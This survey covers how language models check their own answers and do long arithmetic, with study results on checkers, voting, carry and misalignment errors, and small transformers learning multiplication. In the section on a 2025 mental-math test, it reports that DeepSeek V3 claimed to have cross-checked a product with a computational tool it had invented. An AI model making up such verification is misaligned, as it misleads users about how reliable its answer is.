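The checker catches the same 18 mistakes in both cases. Each right answer that it flags reduces the number of right answers by 0.3 on average, so the gain of 7.2 disappears once it flags 24 of the 70 right answers, or about 34%. Consulting the answer key is like using a checker that flags all 30 wrong answers and no right ones, which would raise accuracy to 82%.

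The starting accuracy matters too. If the model gets 95 of the 100 questions right at first, even the better checker lowers accuracy to about 93%, because there are few mistakes to fix and many right answers it could wrongly change. This may partly explain why GPT-4 lost so much accuracy on GSM8K.

### Checks that run as code

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter*, asked GPT-4 to solve MATH problems with Python and then verify each answer with more code, which gave it information it could not get by rereading. If the check came out false, the model revised its solution and checked again, but it kept the answer if the result was true or uncertain.

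| Method | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| No check | 69.7% |
| Check in words | 69.3% |
| Check in code | 73.5% |
| Check in code, with a weighted vote over 16 solutions | 84.3% |

With the same model and problems, checking answers in code improved accuracy, but checking them in words did not. Checking in code helped most in number theory, where accuracy rose from 77.2% to 85.6%, and hardly at all in geometry, where it rose from 53.4% to 54.0%.

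In the weighted vote, answers that passed their check count the most, uncertain ones less and failed ones the least. If the weights were 1, 0.5 and 0.2, for example, two passing solutions with the same answer would score 2 and beat three uncertain solutions that agree on a different answer, which would score 1.5. Weighting makes sense because, on average, about 96% of the answers that passed were right.

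Zhou and colleagues report that the weighted vote always beat a plain one. But 10.8 of the 14.6 points gained came from voting over the 16 solutions, and a plain vote would have captured some of that gain. They did not compare the methods at equal token counts.

### Working backward from the answer

One way to check an answer by a different method is to work backwards from it and compare the result with the question. In the pens problem, three-quarters of the pens remain, so multiplying the answer by 4/3 should give the number that arrived, and dividing that by 268 should give 3,847 boxes. The correct answer, 773,247, passes. The answer from the chain with a slip in it, 773,172, gives about 3,846.6 boxes and fails. The whole-box answer, 773,180, also fails, unless the checker repeats the misreading that produced it.

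Backward checks can also miss an incomplete solution. If a question asks for the smallest positive number divisible by both 4 and 6, then 24 passes a check for divisibility, but the answer is 12. A forward check, which follows the solution step by step, is better suited to finding that the solution never ruled out smaller numbers.

*BiVerify* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines the two. It tests the answer against the question's conditions, then splits the solution into claims and checks them in order. Both checks can call tools for exact calculation. If either check leads the model to change its solution, both must start again, since a pass for the old version doesn't show that the new one is correct.

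Across seven configurations of DeepSeek, GPT and Gemini models, average accuracy on 170 competition problems was 45.6% before any check, 54.4% with backward checks, 61.4% with forward checks and 65.7% with both. The full system corrected 40.3% of the wrong answers and made 4.1% of the right ones wrong. Two earlier systems that check answers with programs made about as many right answers wrong but corrected only 9.4% and 12.2% of the wrong ones.

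The same experiment also tested simpler reviews, and the results partly update the 2023 finding. A plain request to reflect raised average accuracy from 45.6% to 49.5%, and three rounds of criticism and rewriting raised it to 52.2%. The strongest configuration, a DeepSeek model with its reasoning mode on, fell from 88.8% to 84.1% with the request to reflect and to 83.5% with the three rounds. It had far fewer mistakes to repair on these hard problems than most of the other models.

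Even with BiVerify, that strongest configuration stayed at 88.8%. At its average rates of correcting wrong answers and spoiling right ones, the system would leave a starting accuracy of about 91% unchanged and reduce anything higher, though the rates would probably change on easier problems. Zou and colleagues limited the number of rounds, not the tokens, and their comparison with sampling used only three solutions per problem. It is therefore unknown how much computation the gain takes compared with a larger vote.

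### Checking within a single reply

Reasoning models often check their work without a separate request. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* measured how well this works. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, another model introduced a mistake, such as a misplaced decimal point or the wrong operation, and the first model then continued. The results on GSM8K varied widely.

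| Model | No planted error | After a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% |
| QwQ 32B Preview (reasoning model) | 95.2% | 66.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 96.4% | 89.3% |

In one problem, Eliza earns 1.2 times her normal rate for overtime, and the planted error changed this to 1.5. Llama 3.3 corrected the figure to match the problem and recalculated. A model can find errors like this by rereading the question, so these scores may overstate how well models recover from their own misreadings. When a different model had written the opening, QwQ's score after a planted error fell to 24.0%, while DeepSeek-R1's was still 87.0%.

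Some models now check their own work so routinely that a separate review adds less. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait". They found them in 96% of replies from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A model can write these phrases without checking anything, so they are weaker evidence of checking than a corrected answer.

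Researchers have also trained models to judge their own answers. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had small Qwen2.5 models solve problems, then showed them their own answers, half right and half wrong. They rewarded these models only for judging each answer correctly, while other copies received the usual reward for solving problems. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests and the average length of a solution.

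| Model size | Trained to solve | Trained only to judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 20.2%, 1,604 tokens | 21.7%, 1,227 tokens |
| 3 billion | 28.5%, 3,273 tokens | 29.5%, 1,936 tokens |
| 7 billion | 38.9%, 4,458 tokens | 38.4%, 1,152 tokens |

Training a model to judge made it about as good at solving problems, on average, as training it to solve them, and its solutions were much shorter. It did worse on some harder tests, however. The 7-billion-parameter model trained only to judge scored 11.7% on AIME 2025, while the one trained to solve scored 18.1%. Alternating the two kinds of training gave the best average at that size, 40.3%.

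The checks themselves added little to a vote. With 32 solutions per question from the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to judge, adding the model's verdicts to the vote raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 55.2% to 56.4%. For the model without this training, adding verdicts made almost no difference on three tests and lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on a fourth.

In *S²R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to solve, check and retry within one reply. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 51.0% to 84.4% on MATH-500, but the developer's instruction-trained version scored 83.2%, so most of that gain was possible without a checking loop.

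In a more informative comparison, the model checked its answer either by solving the problem again and comparing the results, or by testing the answer without solving the problem again.

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem again | 57% | 9% |
| Tests the answer another way | 68% | 17% |

Solving the problem again made the model more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Ma and colleagues chose the other kind of check for training because it caught more mistakes. In the invented example, though, with the same success rates for new attempts, the two checks would lead to almost the same accuracy, 75.0% and 74.6%, because the second check also rejects more right answers.

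### Checking by another model

If a model tends to accept its own mistakes, a different model may be a better judge. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine benchmarks. The models checked their own solutions, those of other models in the same family, and those of models from other families. The main measure, verifier gain, is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the solver's accuracy. In the invented example, the better checker accepts 63 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so 84% of those it accepts are right and its verifier gain is 14 points.

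That figure estimates what a solver could gain by trying again until the checker accepts an answer. The gain in the example is only 5.1 points because the solver gets one new attempt, which is not checked, and because new attempts succeed less often on questions the model got wrong.

Having a model from a different family check the answers gave the largest gains, while self-checking gave the smallest, with almost no gain for the strongest reasoning models. Checkers accepted wrong solutions more often when the solver's solutions resembled their own. Reinforcement learning made Qwen models better at checking answers from other families but more likely to accept their own mistakes.

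Part of the advantage of checking answers from other model families may come from the choice of solvers. A strong checker is often paired with weaker models, whose many mistakes leave more room for improvement. In such cases, the strong model could have answered the question itself.

Checking also helped more with mathematics and logic than with factual recall, where a checker needs the same knowledge as the solver. A Sudoku grid, for example, is hard to fill in but easy to check by looking at each row, column and box. A matrix product can also be checked quickly, by multiplying both sides of the equation by the same random vector and comparing the results, although Lu and colleagues say that no such shortcut exists.

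*Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) compared a checker's verdict with a vote over four solutions. When a model checked its own answers, its verdicts were never reliable enough to justify overturning a vote with a clear winner. An independent checker's verdicts were reliable enough to justify overturning the vote when it split two, one and one. One checking method accepted at most 5.2% of wrong answers, but it also rejected or abstained on many right ones. It accepted 86.7% of right answers on one benchmark, 60.8% on MATH-500 and 25.0% on a third, so it was least useful on the benchmark where the models most needed help.

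### The same tokens spent on more solutions

The better checker in the invented example ran 100 checks and led to 25 new attempts. If a check takes as many tokens as a solution, the whole procedure, including the 100 original solutions, uses as many tokens as 225 solutions. The comparable alternative is a vote over two or three solutions per question.

Huang and colleagues made this kind of comparison for multi-agent debate, in which copies of a model criticise one another's answers. They ran GPT-3.5 on the full GSM8K test, counting responses instead of tokens, and a single answer scored 76.7%.

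| Responses per question | Debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

Debate beat a single answer but lost to voting, and a second round of debate added nothing.

Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, counted every token that seven methods generated, including critiques and checks. The paper tested three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500. Mirzaei used a pool of 16 solutions per question to calculate how a vote would score with exactly as many tokens as each method used.

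No method was reliably better than voting in any of the 36 comparisons. In ten of them the method was reliably worse, and in all ten a model was inspecting its own output. Only two of those ten results held up after a correction for running all 36 tests.

In one comparison, the model wrote eight solutions, and either the model or a vote chose from the same eight. Voting scored 8.0 and 11.3 points higher on the two benchmarks with the smallest model, but only 2.0 and 1.3 points higher with the largest, which could be chance. Methods that repeatedly revised an answer did not close the gap as much, and were still 3.6 to 10.1 points behind voting at 7 billion parameters.

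Self-checking can also fail unnoticed. Reflexion prompts a model to judge whether its answer is right and retries only if the model marks it wrong. In Mirzaei's tests, the smallest model marked every answer right, so it never retried and Reflexion amounted to ordinary chain-of-thought. These tests covered only small models, and larger ones may judge their own work better.

More thorough checks can use far more tokens than the solutions they examine. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) tested a verifier that either certifies an answer or declines to. One solution by Qwen3-14B took about 5,300 output tokens, while the verifier generated about 44,800 and used another 71,600 as input. One check used as many output tokens as about eight solutions, or as many total tokens as 19 solutions when input is included.

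Over three runs, the verifier certified 105 answers, and 92 of them (87.6%) were right. Voting can also leave a question unanswered when too few solutions agree, and 29 of the 35 answers it kept (82.9%) were right. With so few answers, a gap of roughly five points is weak evidence that the checks were worth running.

For a system that uses a checker, *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) found that as available compute grows, the number of solutions should grow 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the number of checks on each.

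## Long sums and products without a calculator

Voting and checking can only work with the calculations a model produces. Bare sums test how reliable those calculations are, because with no problem to set up, every mistake is an execution error.

Carries make long addition difficult because a model that answers immediately has to work them out before it writes the first digit. For example, 4,444 + 5,555 is 9,999, but 4,445 + 5,555 is 10,000, so adding one to the last digit of the first number changes every digit of the answer.

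Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, proposed an account of how the network does this and why it fails. To find the carry into a column, add up the digits in each column to its right, divide the nearest total by 10, the next by 100 and so on, and add the results. They call this the carry potential, and its whole-number part is the carry. For the thousands column of the two sums above, it works out as follows:

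```
4,444 + 5,555:   9/10 + 9/100 +  9/1,000 = 0.999   no carry
4,445 + 5,555:   9/10 + 9/100 + 10/1,000 = 1.000   carry 1
```

One hypothesis is that the network has only a noisy estimate of the carry potential and rounds it down. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, a column with a potential of 0.95 gets the wrong carry about 31% of the time, compared with less than once in a million for a column with a potential of 0.5.

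### Adding numbers of up to 100 digits

Bie and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier on 10,000 random sums each, 100 at every length from 1 to 100 digits. They asked for only the answer but did not report how much hidden reasoning the models could do first, so some answers may not have been direct. Their generous grading ignored commas and accepted a reply if any number in it was right.

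Without code execution, every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer. Other prompts did not help significantly. Most mistakes matched one of two patterns.

In a **close-carry error**, the first wrong digit is off by one, and the column to its right adds up to 9 or 10, counting any carry it receives. The model wrongly carried if that column adds up to 9 and failed to carry if it adds up to 10. For 11 + 19 = 30, any answer in the twenties is a close-carry error. Columns that add up to 9 or 10 are exactly those that put the carry potential within 0.1 of 1, where Wen and colleagues' account predicts errors. Both sums at the start of this section consist entirely of such columns.

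A **misalignment error** occurs when a model shifts one number sideways before adding. For example, 555,555 + 123,456 = 679,011, but if the first number shifts one place to the left, the sum becomes 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched those of a sum with one number shifted by up to ten places. A random answer would pass that test about 0.002% of the time.

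Close-carry errors and misalignments together cover 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Most of Claude's were close-carry errors, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini's were misalignments. Some of the other mistakes were runaway answers, at least 50% longer than the correct sum and sometimes thousands of digits long. The patterns describe what the wrong answers look like, and a different process inside the network could produce the same digits.

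A misalignment usually makes most of the answer wrong, so it is easier to notice than a close-carry error, which often changes only a digit or two. A reader is unlikely to spot such a small difference in a 60-digit sum.

### Slipping by a whole token

GPT-5 was more accurate when the numbers had a digit count divisible by three, and the difference was clearest for long numbers. It splits numbers into three-digit tokens, so at other lengths the last token holds only one or two digits. Some difficulty remains even at lengths divisible by three. About 60% of random sums of two equally long numbers have one more digit than the numbers being added, so the answer's tokens no longer line up with theirs.

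When models misaligned numbers, they typically shifted them by one whole token, which also suggests that the tokenizer contributes to these errors. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which appear to use three-digit tokens, most often shifted a number by three places. The Gemini models and Gemma 3, which take digits one at a time, most often shifted it by one. However, the models with single-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall. Longer tokens may help by leaving fewer positions to track, though the leftover short token may undo part of the benefit.

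### Errors that strike at random

Close-carry errors seem to occur almost independently of one another. About a fifth of the columns in a random sum are borderline, and Bie and colleagues applied the formula for compounding errors to these columns alone, treating each as a separate risk p.

To test the formula, they selected sums with exactly 15 borderline columns, which are typically about 75 digits long. They set p to match each model's error rate on these sums, then compared how many borderline columns the model got right before its first mistake with the formula's prediction. The match was closest for Gemma 3 27B and looser for some other models, several of which were less likely to make a mistake at the last borderline column. In direct addition, most of the risk of error seems to come from a minority of tokens, much as Arbuzov and colleagues suggested for ordinary text.

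Sums whose digits suggest a long carry that never forms can be harder for language models than sums where a carry runs through every digit. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compared sums with different carry patterns, using three versions of a model from different stages of post-training, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Accuracy was 96.8% to 100% when a carry ran through every digit, but 65.6% to 73.8% on the misleading sums. These scores combine prompts that requested only the answer with prompts that allowed working. A carry through every digit may be easy because the pattern is so regular, whereas the misleading sums require the model to tell similar cases apart.

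Running code removed most of these errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro usually added the numbers with a short Python script. Its remaining mistakes came from skipping the tool call or miscopying the script's output, as described above.

### Products answered at once

Carries can be much larger in multiplication than in adding two numbers, where they never exceed 1. In 99 × 99, the tens column adds up to 81 + 81 plus the 8 carried from the ones column, or 170, so the carry is 17.

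In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested five small open-weight models on 16,991 products, from one digit by one digit up to three digits by four. Each model could write at most ten tokens, which left no room for written working or a tool call. Accuracy ranged from 25.0% for Llama 3.2 3B to 60.8% for Qwen3.5-0.8B. Gemma 4 E2B got 40% of the two-digit by two-digit products right and 0.8% of the three-digit by four-digit ones. For each problem size with enough examples to judge, accuracy fell as the number of carries rose.

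Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average, so they were usually about the right size but had a wrong digit somewhere inside, like 773,947 for the pens problem.

Wen and colleagues' account of carries did not explain these errors, which did not cluster where the carry potential was close to a whole number. When Bolton and colleagues fitted the account to Qwen3.5-2B's errors on two-digit products, it did worse than predicting the same error rate everywhere. When that model got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct one 92.7% of the time, against about 44% by chance. The network seems to track the digit's parity more reliably than the digit itself. The effect was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in Llama and Gemma. In the ten-thousands and hundred-thousands columns, most of Qwen3.5-2B's wrong digits were off by one, as they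 would be after a missed carry.

### Predicting which products fail

Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, found that arithmetic load predicts much of a model's accuracy on products. Arithmetic load is the total number of digits in the two factors multiplied by the number of those digits that aren't zero. For 47 × 36 it is 4 × 4, or 16. The pens product, 3,847 × 268, has a load of 7 × 7, or 49. The rough estimate, 4,000 × 200, also has seven digits, but its load is only 7 × 2, or 14.

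The table estimates each model's accuracy on products typed as ordinary numerals, assuming that none of the digits is zero. The estimates come from a curve of accuracy against load fitted for each model.

| Model | 3,847 × 268 (load 49) | Two 4-digit numbers (load 64) | Two 5-digit numbers (load 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96% | 68% | under 1% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92% | 67% | 3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 92% | 72% | 8% |
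| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 21% | under 1% |
| GPT-4o | 64% | 18% | under 1% |

These estimates are rough, because load explained only about half of the variation in most cases and less for Qwen3-VL-235B. They still show a sudden decline. When each factor gains one digit, GPT-5.4 goes from getting about two in three products right to almost none.

Balter and colleagues also presented the same problems as typed digits, number words, pictures of either and, for some models, speech. The models read the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time in every form, so most of the extra errors came from calculation rather than misreading. Form affected some models more than others. Grok 4.20's accuracy fell to 50% at a load of 70 with typed digits, 62 with a picture of the digits and 51 with a picture of number words, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell to 50% at a load of 53 or 54 in every form.

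The main text of the paper doesn't give reasoning or tool settings, but the length of each model's output suggests how it worked. Gemini 3.1 Pro used at least ten times as many output tokens as the others and took over an hour for each form of the problems, while the others took minutes. It made no mistakes up to a load of 100. Balter and colleagues then tried loads of up to 400, and Gemini began to make mistakes at about 360, the load of 1,632,178,320 × 5,683,473,970. Gemini evidently wrote out long working, and the curves for the other models probably reflect much shorter answers.

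### What a calculation costs in tokens

Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, measured how much text language models need to write to do arithmetic accurately. They tested eight leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 models from 2025, on nine kinds of task. The numbers were positive or negative, had up to 15 significant digits, and ranged in size from tiny fractions to hundreds of trillions. The researchers told the models not to use calculators but could not see what the commercial systems did internally, so they treat those systems' scores as an upper limit on unaided ability.

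| Tasks | Results |
|---|---|
| Finding the smallest or largest number in a list, choosing the interval that contains a number, sorting | Almost every model had perfect scores |
| Adding or subtracting, taking a mean | Excellent with and without long reasoning |
| Multiplying, dividing, raising to a power, calculating a standard deviation | Poor without long reasoning, much better with it |

Each calculation's score is the share of its 15 significant digits that a model got right before its first error, so 20% means about the first three digits were right. On the four hardest tasks, no model without reasoning scored above 60%, or about nine digits. Reasoning models did better but used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single calculation.

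Multiplying two 15-digit numbers by the school method takes 225 single-digit products, so even 5,000 tokens is more than 20 per product. Some of the extra tokens probably go to repeated attempts and checks. Kreitner and colleagues argue that using this many tokens per calculation makes long chains of calculations impractical, so they propose packing each number into one token.

Kreitner and colleagues' strong results on addition are consistent with Bie and colleagues' weak ones, because Kreitner and colleagues tested numbers of at most 15 significant digits, and errors in the long-addition test became common at greater lengths.

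Small calculations take far fewer tokens. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b used 115 tokens to add single digits and 116 to 153 to multiply numbers of one or two digits. Across the models and lengths tested, an ordinary sum took 2,702 tokens on average, while multiplication in base 7, which uses only the digits 0 to 6, took 7,391. The method is the same as in base 10, but models have probably seen far fewer examples of base 7 multiplication.

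### From no perfect score to three

In May 2025, the informal web test *are llms any good at mental math* gave 50 models seven multiplication problems, from 12 × 12 up to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. None got the last one right. OpenAI's reasoning models did best, and o3 and o4-mini were among those that solved the other six.

The published replies show models writing out their working, and in one of them a single slip carried through to the answer. To multiply 1,234,567 by 8,901,234, OpenAI's o3-mini correctly rewrote the second number as 9,000,000 − 98,766. It then rewrote 98,766 as 100,000 − 234, when it should have subtracted 1,234. Every later step was correct, so the answer was too small by 1,234,567 × 1,000. DeepSeek V3, working on the same product, wrote that it had cross-checked its result with "a reliable computational tool", which it had made up.

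The results page, *LLM Mental Math* (2025), added models on June 15, 2026, this time with five attempts at each product. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 right. Qwen 3.7 Plus got 34, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 32, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 Mini each got 30, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite got 10.

The comparison with 2025 is weaker than it looks, because the answer key for the first run was wrong on the hardest product. The checking program was written in JavaScript, which stores whole numbers exactly only up to about nine quadrillion, so it rounded the true value of 121,932,631,112,635,269. A model that got the product right could have been marked wrong, and the older models did not take the corrected test. The two factors also follow a well-known digit pattern, so their product may appear in training data.

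The page does not state whether reasoning or tools were on in 2026, but GPT-5.4 Mini's score suggests that at least one was. Even if it got every attempt at the four easiest products right, it must also have succeeded in at least 10 of the 15 attempts at the three hardest, which have loads above 130. In Balter and colleagues' test, the full-size GPT-5.4 almost never succeeded at a load of 100.

### The GPT-6 and Gemini 4 generation

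In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) describes a more careful test, run on October 31, 2026, of GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, all at high reasoning effort. Each model had up to 32,768 tokens per question, including its reasoning, and the description mentions no tools. Mohsenvand fixed the 220 problems and the scoring rule in advance. There were 20 problems at each length, with sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of two numbers of 2 to 20 digits each. The table shows how many of the 20 each model got right at some of the longer lengths, and its total.

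| Model | Sums, 100 digits | Sums, 300 digits | Sums, 1,000 digits | Products, 10 digits | Products, 20 digits | All 220 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 20 | 217 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 20 | 20 | 216 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 18 | 9 | 20 | 20 | 207 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19 | 18 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 199 |
| Mistral-Large-4 | 14 | 7 | 0 | 20 | 7 | 168 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 3 | 149 |
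| Qwen3.5-27B | 8 | 1 | 0 | 14 | 7 | 121 |

The three leading commercial models got every product right, and every sum of up to 100 digits. Products of 20-digit numbers have a load of up to 1,600, far beyond the point where GPT-5.4 failed in the earlier test. The models are newer and also had room for long written work, and the test can't separate the effects of these two differences.

A perfect score on 20 problems is also compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14%. The 120 products together are stronger evidence, since getting all of them right puts the likely error rate below about 2.5%.

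GPT-6.1 Sol got three sums wrong in a set with 28,800 columns of digits, or roughly one wrong sum per 9,600 columns. Its wrong replies and those of Claude Opus 5.5 had no visible sign of error. They were complete and well within the token limit, and they differed from the correct sum in between one and 637 digits. Gemini 4 Argon ran out of tokens in nine of its 13 failures. The limit allows about 33 tokens per column for a 1,000-digit sum, which leaves little room for checking. Most of the open-weight models' failures also came from running out of tokens, though Gemma 4 31B usually finished its reply and got the answer wrong.

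The newest models still depend heavily on writing out their working. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, without tools, on tasks that most people find easy. Only 12 of the 544 prompts are plain arithmetic, so the closest evidence comes from a group of 160 that also covers sorting, editing strings and following strict instructions. Each task comes in four versions, and the main score is the chance that a model gets all four right four times in a row.

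On this group, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 83.3% at their highest settings. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 97.5% with high reasoning effort but 55.1% with low effort. On prompts that test vision, its score was only three points lower with low effort than with high.

Models, especially small ones, can work out the correct result and still give a wrong answer. Kelly and colleagues found 132 cases in which a model made a mistake while carrying out a simple procedure on text, 111 of them from the smallest models. In 42 of the 132, the model reached the right result step by step and then gave a different final answer.

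### Making every step checkable

Mohsenvand's system got all 220 problems right using Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that solved only 23 by itself. An ordinary program lays out the problem on a grid and shows the model three squares at a time, such as a carry and the two digits below it. The model returns the result in one forward pass, and the program writes it down and moves to the next three squares.

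Each step depends only on its three squares, so the model can receive only 2,446 different inputs. Mohsenvand trained it until it got every one right, and proved in Lean that this makes it exact on numbers of any length, provided the surrounding program is correct. Testing cannot give ordinary chain-of-thought this kind of guarantee, because each step also depends on the steps before it, and a model could pass any finite set of tests and still fail on a longer problem.

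The system is partway between unaided arithmetic and a calculator, since the model computes every digit but conventional code controls where it looks. After being trained to use the system in conversation, the model scored 49.1% on 1,069 GSM8K problems not used in its development, compared with 54.9% for the original model. Accuracy fell both when it used the squared paper and when it answered directly, which suggests that the training had damaged its reasoning about word problems.

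## How models learn and store arithmetic

Mohsenvand's program breaks the work into steps, but ordinary training supplies only a problem and its answer, and many small changes to the weights must produce a method for getting from one to the other. Researchers study the result by training small networks on arithmetic alone, where they control all the data, and by examining finished language models that learned arithmetic from text.

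### The digits of a product

Ordinary training fails most visibly at multiplication, and the formulas for the digits of a product show what a network has to learn. Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at 0, so that 12 has a₀ = 2 and a₁ = 1, and 34 has b₀ = 4 and b₁ = 3. For column k of the answer:

```
column sum   s_k = all products a_i × b_j with i + j = k, added up
total        t_k = s_k + the carry from column k − 1
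digit        c_k = the last digit of t_k
carry        r_k = t_k without its last digit
```

For 12 × 34, the column sums are 8, 10 and 3, and there is one carry.

| Column | Products | Column sum | Carry in | Total | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 2 × 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Tens | 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 1 × 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

In multiplication, each digit of the answer depends on all the columns to its right, but only through the carry, so a network that has the total for one column no longer needs the products that were added to get it. When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, the thousands digit depends on ten products, four in its own column and six that contribute to the carry.

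### Training with disappearing steps

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small transformers (two layers with four attention heads each) from scratch on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers. They wrote all numbers with the ones digit first, so that the networks produced digits in the order in which carries propagate.

A network trained only on problems and answers got about 81% of individual digits right but under 1% of whole products. A network with 12 layers and eight heads did no better.

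Another copy of the two-layer network started with written working, which the researchers then took away. This method, called implicit chain-of-thought, deletes a few tokens from the start of the working after each pass through the training data. In simplified form, with the digits in their usual order, the training text for 12 × 34 changes like this:

```
12 × 34 =  48 + 360 (408)  = 408
12 × 34 =  360 (408)       = 408
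12 × 34 =  (408)           = 408
12 × 34 =                    408
```

By the end of training, the network received only the problem and produced only the answer, and it got all 1,000 test products right. The same two-layer network had failed when trained without the intermediate steps that were later removed, so the failure was not due to a lack of capacity. This fits the theory, in which multiplication needs only a shallow circuit.

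Ordinary training can bring a much larger network close to full accuracy. Bai, Pres and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which a model with 2 billion parameters levelled off at 95%.

### What the attention heads store

In the successful network, each first-layer head usually attends to just two digits, one from each factor, and stores a weighted blend of them at the current position in the text. The second layer later collects the relevant blends.

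To multiply 1,234 by 5,678, the network reads the digits in reverse, as 4321 × 8765. The hundreds column is 2 × 8 + 3 × 7 + 4 × 6 = 61, and a carry of 5 brings the total to 66, so the digit is 6. The network pairs the digits it needs long before it writes the hundreds digit. When it reads the 8, first-layer attention heads pair it with the 2. When it reads the 6, one head pairs the 3 with the 7 and another pairs the 4 with the 6. The pairs that determine the carry are stored at other positions. To write the hundreds digit, two second-layer heads look back at all these positions and gather the pairs.

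Two tests support this account. The researchers swapped one input digit at a time and measured which output digits' scores changed. The effects matched the formulas in the successful network, but the ordinary one lacked the links from early input digits to the middle of the answer. They also fitted a simple formula, called a probe, to read the column total from each network's internal values, and it was far more accurate on the successful network.

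### Why the middle digits stay unlearned

The ordinary network learned the ones, tens and first digits of the answer almost at once, and the hundreds digit later. The other four digits were then the only source of error, but further training never eliminated their errors. Bai, Pres and colleagues conclude that training had reached a state that small changes to the weights could not improve, and that the network still lacked the long-range links the middle digits need.

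The formulas may explain why training does not build those links one by one. In 1,234 × 5,678, the thousands column is the sum of 8, 14, 18, 20 and a carry of 6, which is 66. A network that computed only three of the four products would still usually get the digit wrong, so its error would barely fall. By contrast, the ones digit needs only one product, and the first digit depends mostly on the leading digits of the factors.

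The researchers tested their diagnosis by adding a second training signal. As the network wrote each digit, two of its second-layer heads also had to predict the column total. For 12 × 34, the targets would be 8, 10 and 4. With this signal, the two-layer network reached 99% accuracy without seeing any written steps. The result confirms the diagnosis, but the method requires someone who knows the algorithm to supply the totals, so it is of little use for tasks whose intermediate values nobody can list.

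Extra characters in the answer can also help. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), a small network learned four-digit multiplication when a space came before each digit of the answer. The network used the space to hold the incoming carry, and its internal values for different carries lay along a ring. In 2022, rows of dots did not help large language models, probably because the models had not been trained to use dots this way.

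### The dispute over distance

Zichao Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that the long-range dependencies come from writing the digits in a row, not from multiplication itself. Each step of the school method involves only neighbouring digits.

Wei writes both factors in binary and puts the products of their digits in a grid. At each step, values outside the first column move one row down and one column to the left, which takes every product to the row for its place value. In the first column, each square keeps its remainder after division by 2 and passes the carry down. For 3 × 3, which is 11 × 11 in binary:

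```
          start    step 1   step 2   step 3
ones      1 1      1 0      1 0      1 0
twos      1 1      2 0      0 0      0 0
fours     0 0      1 0      2 0      0 0
eights    0 0      0 0      0 0      1 0
```

Reading the first column from the bottom gives 1001, which is 9. No square ever needed information from beyond its immediate neighbours.

A network with 321 parameters learned this rule in 15 seconds from numbers of two to six binary digits. It then multiplied numbers of up to 4,096 binary digits (about 1,230 decimal digits) without an error in the 50 pairs Wei tested at each of the longer lengths. After every step, a program rounds each square to a whole number, which removes small errors before they build up.

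The experiment shows that no single step of multiplication needs information from across the whole problem. It is weaker evidence about why transformers fail, because Wei changed much more than the layout. A program first multiplied every pair of digits and placed the results in the grid. Training supplied the correct next step from every stage of the calculation, and the longest products took 4,106 steps. A carry still travels from one end of the number to the other, but it moves one square at a time. Wei does not count this as long-range dependency, so the dispute is partly about definitions.

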